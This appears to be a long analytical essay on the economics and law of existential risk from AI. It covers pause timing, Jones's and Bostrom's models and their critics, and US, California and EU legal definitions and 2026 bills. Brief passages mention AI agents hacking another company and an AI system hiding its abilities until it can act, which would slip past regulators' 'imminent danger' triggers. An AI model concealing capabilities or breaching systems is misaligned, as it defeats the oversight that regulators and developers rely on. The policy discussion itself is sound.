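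*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets a limit on the monthly risk that developers may run, so the timing of a pause matters. The pause must start before the risk exceeds this limit, last long enough for safety research to keep the risk below the limit when development resumes, and end before a rival catches up. If the developer's lead is too short, no pause can meet all three conditions.

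Some opponents of a pause also base their case on existential risk. The LessWrong essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk: "if no one builds it, everyone dies." It argues that huge investment has driven recent progress in AI, and that if a pause broke that momentum, investors might leave and progress would depend on computer chips gradually improving.

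This is Bostrom's argument about permanent stagnation, applied to one technology. Its strength depends on how likely a pause is to become permanent. If a pause would cut the launch risk from 10 to 5 per cent, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent were below about 5 per cent. If it would cut the risk from 50 to 25 per cent, that chance could be as high as a third. But even if investors left, chips would still improve, though more slowly, so the likely result would be a long delay rather than a permanent pause. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, an extra 20 years would add about two percentage points of risk.

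The researcher Katja Grace thinks a very long halt is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares people who worry about one to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are not going to forget about it. She also thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She seems right that people would remain interested, but they might not be free to start again, because an authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might also be able to prevent it from resuming.

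Other opponents accept that the danger is great but doubt that a pause would reduce it. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments ratified when there were five recognised nuclear powers. Four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The essay credits American protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to build their own. Supporters of a pause could answer that nuclear weapons have spread slowly if only four countries have acquired them in more than 50 years, and that a delay of even ten years could be enough if safety researchers used it well. But a treaty on AI may work less well than the nuclear one, because nuclear weapons need rare materials, while people can copy software.

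Any mutual pause would also need the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, to agree. The Irish Times described President Trump as indifferent to the risks and more concerned with competing against China, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". Suspicion of the companies' motives is another obstacle. The Irish Times noted that they might want to spend less on the race or form a comfortable cartel, but still thought it rational to slow down when risks are unknown, possibly huge and hard to contain.

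Bostrom returned to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he judged it by the interests of people now alive. He left for future work the question of which date would minimise existential risk.

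## Counting only the people alive now

The case for maxipok depends mostly on future people, but many voters care much more about people alive today. If we count only people alive now, extinction is bad mainly because it would kill about eight billion people. That may still be enough reason for governments to spend far more on safety. It is a weaker reason to delay superintelligence, because many of the people the delay is meant to protect would die of other causes during it.

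### A case that taxpayers could accept

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments can't base policy on the longtermist argument because it demands too much. If losing all future generations outweighs everything else, almost any sacrifice is worth making for a slightly lower risk. A government that believed this might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from research with even a tiny risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents spent their whole lives there, training to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it.

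They instead recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use when regulating things like road safety. This requires putting a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so economists say the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by measuring how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

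Shulman and Thornley consider disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for this century of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war, for a total risk of about 17 per cent. Spread evenly, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. Over the next ten years, an average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's figure for AI also covers takeovers that leave people alive, so it may overstate the risk of death from AI. On the other hand, his figure for pandemics excludes those that would kill billions but allow humanity to recover.

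The programme they recommend includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, research on AI safety, and taking American nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert. Its most expensive item is a network to monitor waterways and sewage for new germs. The programme would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they judge that it would cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

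| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Share that goes to Americans already alive | $517 billion |

The programme is therefore worth its cost even if we ignore foreigners and everyone not yet born. The inputs are also conservative. If the programme cuts the risk by 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits are more than five times the cost. If we also use the main value of $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

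The weakest input is the programme's estimated effect on risk, which is a judgement that nobody can check. But the estimate could be somewhat too high without changing the result, because the programme needs to cut the risk by about 0.08 percentage points to break even for Americans now alive.

The evidence for the pandemic measures is better. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. A government could therefore fund them without accepting any estimate of extinction risk.

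### What the cheaper target leaves out

Cost-benefit analysis and Maxipok set different priorities. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is 50 times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one. Preventing nuclear war is therefore an excellent way to save people now alive, but less urgent as a way to protect humanity's potential. Refuges in which a few thousand people could survive a disaster and rebuild would save almost nobody now alive, but they might allow humanity to recover from a disaster that would otherwise cause extinction.

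Shulman and Thornley still expect cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. One reason is that the best measures are justified under both approaches. Another is that each measure reduces the benefit of adding the next. In their example, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second, so either alone would remove 0.5 percentage points. Once a government has paid for one, adding the other would remove only 0.25 points.

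This is plausible for pandemics, where many useful measures are cheap. It is less convincing for AI if making a large difference requires holding back a very profitable technology. A longtermist government might accept that cost when one guided by cost-benefit analysis would not, so the two could leave humanity with very different levels of risk.

Governments could pay for refuges if citizens wanted them for moral reasons. The US Justice Department has already counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American would pay $5 a year to protect humanity's distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade citizens to pay more, and to commit to not pressing governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

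### Jones's estimate for AI

The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a disease that might kill about 0.3 per cent of them. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

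Removing the whole risk would be worth that much. How much we should spend depends on how much of the risk the money would remove, and Jones builds a model that accounts for this.

| Input | Main value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Part of that share that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
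| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

If a country spends the equivalent of *Y* years of its GDP on safety in total, the remaining risk with the main values is:

1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^*Y*)

No amount of spending can remove more than half the risk. Spending one year's worth of GDP removes half of this reducible risk, and spending a second year's worth removes half of the reducible risk that remains.

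With these values, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 per cent of its GDP on AI safety every year for ten years. The share falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, and to 5.9 per cent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It also falls if spending works much better than he assumes, because the country then needs to spend less. The share rises to 29.5 per cent if people value later generations as much as one more population like today's, but with twice as much life ahead of each person.

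Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations. It was zero in 33 per cent of them, generally because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

These shares look too high for the model's own inputs. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, and if a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 a person. The model appears to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If we include the cost of all ten, even the first dollar is not worth spending unless the initial risk is above about 2.5 per cent. At the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent, spending several per cent of GDP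 would be worthwhile.

Jones's more modest claim, that we should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, is easier to defend. This would cost about $8,500 a person over ten years, so to be worthwhile it would have to cut the risk of death by about 0.085 percentage points. Whether it would depends on how well the first few billion dollars work. In Jones's main case, $400 billion would cut the risk by about 0.005 points, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect that sum to achieve at least 20 times as much across their three dangers. Their figure seems more reasonable for early spending, since researchers usually try the most promising ideas first, but neither figure was measured.

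Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, was the paper's discussant at a conference in July 2025. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he called it "admirably bold" but doubted the comparison with Covid-19. Covid deaths were plain to see and the cost of staying at home was fairly well defined, but it is less clear what spending on AI safety would achieve. He also suggested a comparison with climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP.

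He also questioned whether we can separate safety spending from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies build AI. If a safety rule makes a company postpone a product, the lost benefits count against the rule. He noted possible bias in the surveys behind the risk estimates, and questioned the assumption in Jones's main calculation that human extinction is no worse than the deaths of all the individuals. Finally, a government doesn't have to choose a ten-year budget now, since it will learn more about the danger as AI develops.

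### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones's spending model assumes that someone will develop AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks whether we should use AI at all if it brings both rapid growth and a risk of extinction. He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent for each year we run it, with a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone.

A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year therefore risks 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's, to gain 10 per cent. That is worthwhile at first, but as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

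How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, they should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three total risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that wellbeing approaches an upper limit, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never switch it on, because they would be risking 12 per cent to gain 10.

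In a second model, the risk comes all at once and AI may also lengthen lives. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in this model from 100 years to 200.

| How fast extra consumption loses its value | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

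Longer life makes such a difference because extra years lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. Someone with a comfortable house gains little from a third television, but may gain a great deal from another century in good health. If nobody lived longer, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk to only 7.1 and 2.6 per cent in the last two rows.

Economists disagree about which row is most realistic. Jones finds it unappealing to accept as much risk as the first row implies. But Lashkari cites studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income, and these imply that extra consumption loses its value even more slowly than in the first row. The answer may also differ between people, because someone very poor has more to gain from growth and so might accept a risk that a rich person would refuse.

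Houlden (2024), in a summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma*, notes that Jones's first model compares AI with no growth. When he allows for ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year without AI, people have less reason to gamble, and in one case the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

In the second model, caring more about the future makes us more cautious if AI brings only growth, but not if AI also lengthens lives, because future people would live longer too. In that case, with very little discounting, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan would double the number of people alive at any time, so someone who adds up wellbeing would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction to achieve it.

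Jones points out that his models treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because both give each person a one in ten chance of dying. Under Maxipok, only the chance of extinction would count.

### Bostrom's 97 per cent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared our aims could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

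His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let *L*₀ be people's average remaining life expectancy without it, *L*₁ their life expectancy if it succeeds, and *x* the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Launching gives people (1 − *x*) × *L*₁ years on average, so it lengthens their lives if:

*x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

Bostrom takes *L*₀ to be 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus the median age. For *L*₁, he supposes everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

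This number depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it also made life twice as good, each year after the launch would count double, and the limit would be 67 per cent.

When a reader took Bostrom's model to mean that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, he replied that it shows only when launching would increase life expectancy, and leaves out many things that matter. One is the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower. Another is that few people would think 1,400 years exactly 35 times as good as 40. Most of us would refuse a coin toss that either doubled our remaining life or ended it at once.

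### How long the living should wait

In his second model, Bostrom lets safety researchers reduce the launch risk by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, his formula for the best launch date implies that we should launch when the risk reaches:

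(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

With life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, *m*₀ is 2.5 per cent and *m*₁ is 0.07 per cent. The table shows the best choices under the formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its current level | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
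| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, so people might as well launch unless the risk is extremely high. They also don't need to wait long if progress is very fast.

If we cared only about humanity's survival, with a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a launch risk that fell by a tenth each year, we would wait until the launch risk reached about 1 per cent. If we counted only the people alive now, we should launch at 19 per cent. Nearly all of the difference arises because the second calculation uses each person's annual risk of dying, which is much larger than humanity's annual risk of extinction.

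That second risk may be too high for short delays. A constant death rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan, but 170,000 people die each day, which comes to only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At this lower rate, the living should wait until the launch risk falls to about 6 per cent. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so for a delay of ten or 20 years the best time to launch is probably when the risk is between 6 and 19 per cent. Bostrom's conclusion that waiting does real harm to people alive now still holds, but the harm from the first few years looks smaller than in his model.

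He then changes the model's assumptions one at a time. Discounting future years of life favours a later launch, because distant centuries count for less while dying soon counts for almost as much as before. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the 19 per cent stopping point falls to 15 per cent. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin sooner. Assuming that extra years are worth less to someone who already expects many also favours waiting somewhat longer.

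Giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. Old and sick people may not survive a delay, and poor people have less to lose and more to gain. Some people think 70 years is a full life and later years add little, which would favour waiting for the sake of the young. Bostrom answers that old age seems less worth having mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds were unwilling to give up more than one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

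Bostrom's most important change is to divide the wait into two periods. In the first, researchers are still trying to build a system capable of superintelligence, so they can only study weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but nobody has fully deployed it. He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months of this second period, because researchers can examine the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year, then slow as they run out of easier problems.

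A short pause once the system exists reduces the risk much more than the same delay would earlier. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause then for months or a few years. Where people can also choose how quickly to reach that point, they often do better to hurry, so that the period when a pause helps most comes sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also considers what people should do if they don't know how dangerous the system is. In this version, the starting risk could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and researchers run a new safety test each time they reduce the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails a test 30 per cent of the time. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but repeated failures are a strong warning. People should therefore launch after a run of good results and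 keep working after bad ones, rather than fix a date in advance. This helps only if those in charge are prepared to stop when the tests go badly.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. A government ban could last too long or push the work into secret military programmes. An early pause could also make people less willing to stop later, when stopping would do more good.

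### Consent, children and other cures

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has followed Bostrom's work on AI risk for years, was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He accepts that one person shouldn't be able to veto superintelligence for everyone, but thinks nobody should take such a risk without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people.

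The comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, because a surgeon who believes an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's consent. Many people might refuse Bostrom's gamble even if it would raise their life expectancy. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom's calculations measure how long and how well people would live, but take little account of what else they want.

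Many people want their children to grow up and humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. That reasoning covers only people who already exist. If someone alive now wants there to be people in 500 years, a launch that killed everyone would frustrate that preference.

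Critics in online discussions of the paper put this more sharply. In Bostrom's model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. Yet it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the gamble worse. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the killing would produce extremely unequal outcomes.

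Both replies are reasonable, but neither is a reason to give no weight to the continuation of humanity. Giving it a little weight makes a large difference. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. People who cared only about living longer would wait nine years and launch at 19 per cent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at about 6 per cent.

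Other critics argued that superintelligence isn't the only way to live longer. Medical researchers might slow ageing without it, perhaps with the help of less powerful AI, and frozen bodies or preserved brains might one day be revived. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait. In the paper, he imagines a case where we expect medicine to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then do people less harm than waiting ten years does now. But he thinks progress against ageing has been slow, and very few people have chosen to be frozen. He does not estimate how likely a medical breakthrough is, so his main results don't show how much that possibility should affect the wait.

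The models also treat death as the worst outcome. If superintelligence might instead trap people in permanent misery or servitude, longer lives could make failure worse. Even someone who cared only about existing people would then have a reason to wait.

Häggström suspects that Bostrom can defend the paper as an exercise while others use it as a reason to hurry, and he fears that policymakers will take it literally. Bostrom told his critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, and so worth studying separately. But he hasn't worked out which timing would be best for humanity's survival, and someone who gives weight to both views would need to know that too.

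### Spending more and waiting less

Spending money and delaying the launch can both make superintelligence safer, but people die during a delay. Suppose a safety programme cuts the risk that superintelligence kills everyone by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives on average. A year's delay that achieved the same cut would also save 80 million on average, but about 62 million people would die during that year, many of whom a successful superintelligence might have saved. The delay is therefore only just worthwhile, whereas the programme costs money but doesn't postpone the launch.

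The hope of much longer lives after a successful launch gives people alive now stronger reasons to pay for safety and to want the launch sooner. If they could live for 1,400 years, a failed launch would destroy far more than the 40 years they now expect, so preventing failure would be worth more money. But someone who died a month before a successful launch would lose those extra centuries too.

The two aims can conflict over a single policy. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used to train AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Bostrom observes that taxes on data centres would probably slow AI, and a chip tax might do the same. If a chip tax delayed superintelligence by six months, about 31 million people would die in the meantime, so the tax would have to cut the launch risk by roughly 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. Under Maxipok, with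 a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a cut of about 0.05 points would be enough.

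## Writing the aim into law and government

A government that wants to tax AI chips or delay a dangerous launch has to pass a law, and officials and courts need to know what that law covers. Legislators have so far written laws that refer to human extinction, to disasters that kill a given number of people, or to large-scale harm of many kinds, rather than to anything as broad as Maxipok. These aims are easier to apply, but each leaves out or blurs some of the futures that Bostrom wants to prevent.

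### What the legal texts cover

In December 2022, the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The Act, codified in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide.

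Congress therefore kept only one of Bostrom's four classes. Under the Act, a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be at most a global catastrophic risk, in the same category as a war from which humanity recovers. In one respect the legal definition is wider than Bostrom's. If our descendants gradually turned themselves into a wiser and happier species, humanity would have gone extinct on a literal reading of the Act, but Bostrom would say it had survived.

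The Act also uses the phrase "global catastrophic and existential threats", which Congress defined much more loosely. The definition includes anything that might cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, so a long national blackout could qualify. An earlier version of the bill had reserved the phrase for threats to civilisation "at the global scale" or to human survival. Supporters also used "existential" loosely. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, for example, applied "existential threats" to pandemics and climate change in general.

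California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companies that train the most powerful AI models. The text in AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident and happen in one of the ways listed in the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises these as expert help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and escape from the control of the developer or user. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill with a threshold of 100 people.

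The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" as risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 lists four such risks that developers should always assess, including loss of control.

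In the Pact for the Future (2024), United Nations members warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" without defining existential risk, a term from philosophy. In a more specific declaration in 1997, UNESCO asked present generations to ensure the "perpetuation of humankind", which Bostrom would welcome. It also asked them not to undermine "the nature and form of human life", which could rule out changes to human biology that he thinks might be desirable. Neither text is legally binding.

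The table asks whether each definition covers a permanent world tyranny that takes power without killing anyone.

| Text | Term | What it covers | Does the tyranny count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2013 | Existential risk | Premature extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | Yes |
| US Act, 2022 | Existential risk | Human extinction | No |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No |
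| EU AI Act, 2024 | Systemic risk | Large-scale harm from highly capable models | Yes, if such a model helps to cause it, but so do much smaller harms |
| UN Pact for the Future, 2024 | Existential risk | Not defined | Unclear |

If legislators leave a term undefined, American courts usually start from its ordinary meaning, which would be a poor guide to "existential risk". *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023), which reports five studies with 4,365 participants, found that people often expect words in a law to carry a technical meaning. But specialists don't agree on the technical meaning of "existential risk". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes writers on AI for confusing existential, catastrophic and extreme risk, and proposes that "existential risk" should mean primarily the risk of extinction. A legislature that wants the term to include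 tyranny would be wise to say so in the law.

### Why countable harm is easier to enforce

A prosecutor can count deaths and estimate the cost of a damaged power station, but to prove that an event had destroyed humanity's potential, she would have to show what people could otherwise have achieved, how good it would have been, and that nobody could ever repair the loss. Even strong evidence might not prove that last point because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a low estimated chance of recovery does not establish that a collapse is irreversible.

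Extinction is easier to define, but no court would exist afterwards to punish it, so a law against it has to penalise what people do beforehand. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. A company can be fined for breaking these rules even if no one has been hurt. The figure of 50 people only determines which risks it must assess.

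This is a sensible way to use a number, but above the threshold the law treats 51 deaths and eight billion as the same kind of event, which is a problem for anyone who cares mainly about existential risk. Suppose a company can afford only one of two precautions. The first removes a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would kill 100 people, which saves one life on average. The second removes a one in 100,000 chance of human extinction, which saves 80,000 lives on average, even if we ignore future generations. The legal definition gives the company no reason to prefer the second.

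Requiring a single incident also excludes slow disasters. If people gradually handed decisions over to AI systems until they could no longer take any of them back, there might never be a single incident that killed 50 people. And some tests of causation exclude unlikely disasters. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. On a strict reading, a one in 1,000 chance of extinction would fail that test, although few things would matter more under Maxipok.

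Many precautions work against both small and large disasters. A developer that stops its model from helping terrorists make a virus that kills 60 people has probably also made it harder to get its help making one that kills billions. The narrower law is least adequate for dangers that come without a smaller disaster first as a warning.

### The assessment that Congress ordered

The American Act of 2022 asks officials to measure existential risk, not to reduce it. Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to report on global catastrophic and existential risk. The report had to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a forecast of whether it would rise or fall over the next ten, and an explanation of what limited his ability to assess it. The estimate of total risk is close to what a follower of Maxipok would need, and it is subject to all the difficulties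 of measuring such a probability.

The report appeared in October 2024, about ten months late. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at a research centre that RAND runs for the department, examined asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, largely because of human activity. According to RAND's summary, the consequences they considered were deaths, unstable ecosystems, unstable societies and reduced human capability. The last is closer to Bostrom's "potential" than anything in Congress's definition.

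The Act did little to ensure that anyone would use these findings. It gives the Secretary no new authority "except to coordinate and facilitate" the assessments and reports. A Senate committee's version, described in *Senate Report 117-254*, would have set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, but Congress left it out of the final law.

The Act's other main requirement is that officials plan how to provide Americans with food, water, shelter and medical care after a disaster. Under the U.S. Code, they must assume that power, hospitals and communications have failed, that state governments barely function, and that the army is busy or unable to help. They must then test the plan in an exercise. Good plans might keep a collapse from becoming permanent, so they could reduce existential risk as well as save lives, although they would do nothing against a hostile superintelligence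 that had already taken control.

Congress asked for a new assessment only every ten years, which puts the next one in December 2033. That may be often enough for supervolcanoes, but for AI, officials could still be relying on a report from 2024 long after the systems it described had become obsolete.

### The American proposals of 2026

Congress became more interested in preventing AI disasters after AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition told Senate leaders that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and asked for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. President Trump, however, called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI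 scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The table shows where four proposals stood on 4 December 2026. None had become law.

| Proposal | Main power | Danger it aims at | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside audits, and power to suspend dangerous development | Catastrophic harm of many kinds | Introduced in July, since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety rules, and emergency power to stop a model | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security | Discussion draft |
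| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Dangerous advanced models | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Loss of control, including AI that dominates people | Announced in September |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that three of these bills, FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws. They differ in when the government can step in.

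Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a company whose actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a similar emergency power under the SAFE AI Act for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". These conditions protect companies from arbitrary orders. But if an AI system hid its abilities until it was ready to use them, officials might have no evidence of an immediate danger until it was too late to act.

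The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so the decision would come earlier. This would still work only if evaluators found the danger, and a system could cause harm inside the company before anyone applied to release it. The SAFE AI draft would partly address this by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, which comes closest to dealing with a danger that appears suddenly. However, Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

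Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid the problem of timing by banning a kind of system outright. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the American government. The second half describes something like permanent disempowerment, which the Act of 2022 leaves out. The first half depends only on ability, so it would also cover a perfectly safe system that matched human thinking. If every country adopted such a ban permanently, Bostrom might well call the result permanent stagnation. An American ban alone could not have that effect, but it also could not stop anyone else from building the system.

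None of the four bills requires officials to judge how good the distant future will be. Members of Congress can support the bills out of fear of extinction, cyberattacks or the loss of American power, without agreeing on which threat is the most serious.

### Force as a last resort

The bills give officials limited powers over companies. Maxipok sets no such limits, and in 2002 Bostrom took its reasoning much further, arguing that countries should be ready to use force against one another in an extreme case.

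Bostrom gives the example of a laboratory that has built an assembler, a machine that can make almost anything atom by atom. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. People could use them to make tiny self-replicating robots that would consume the biosphere, and a defence against these robots is much harder to build. Bostrom thinks responsible countries should agree to restrict the technology temporarily and monitor its use until a defence is ready. He thinks they should put pressure on any country that refuses to join and, if persuasion fails, threaten or attack it.

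He argues that developing the technology without adequate regulation would count as "an act of aggression", because it would endanger everyone more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He says respect for national sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for inaction in such a case. But the danger must be highly probable, any force used must be no greater than necessary, and it may be right to compensate the country's people, many of whom will have done nothing wrong.

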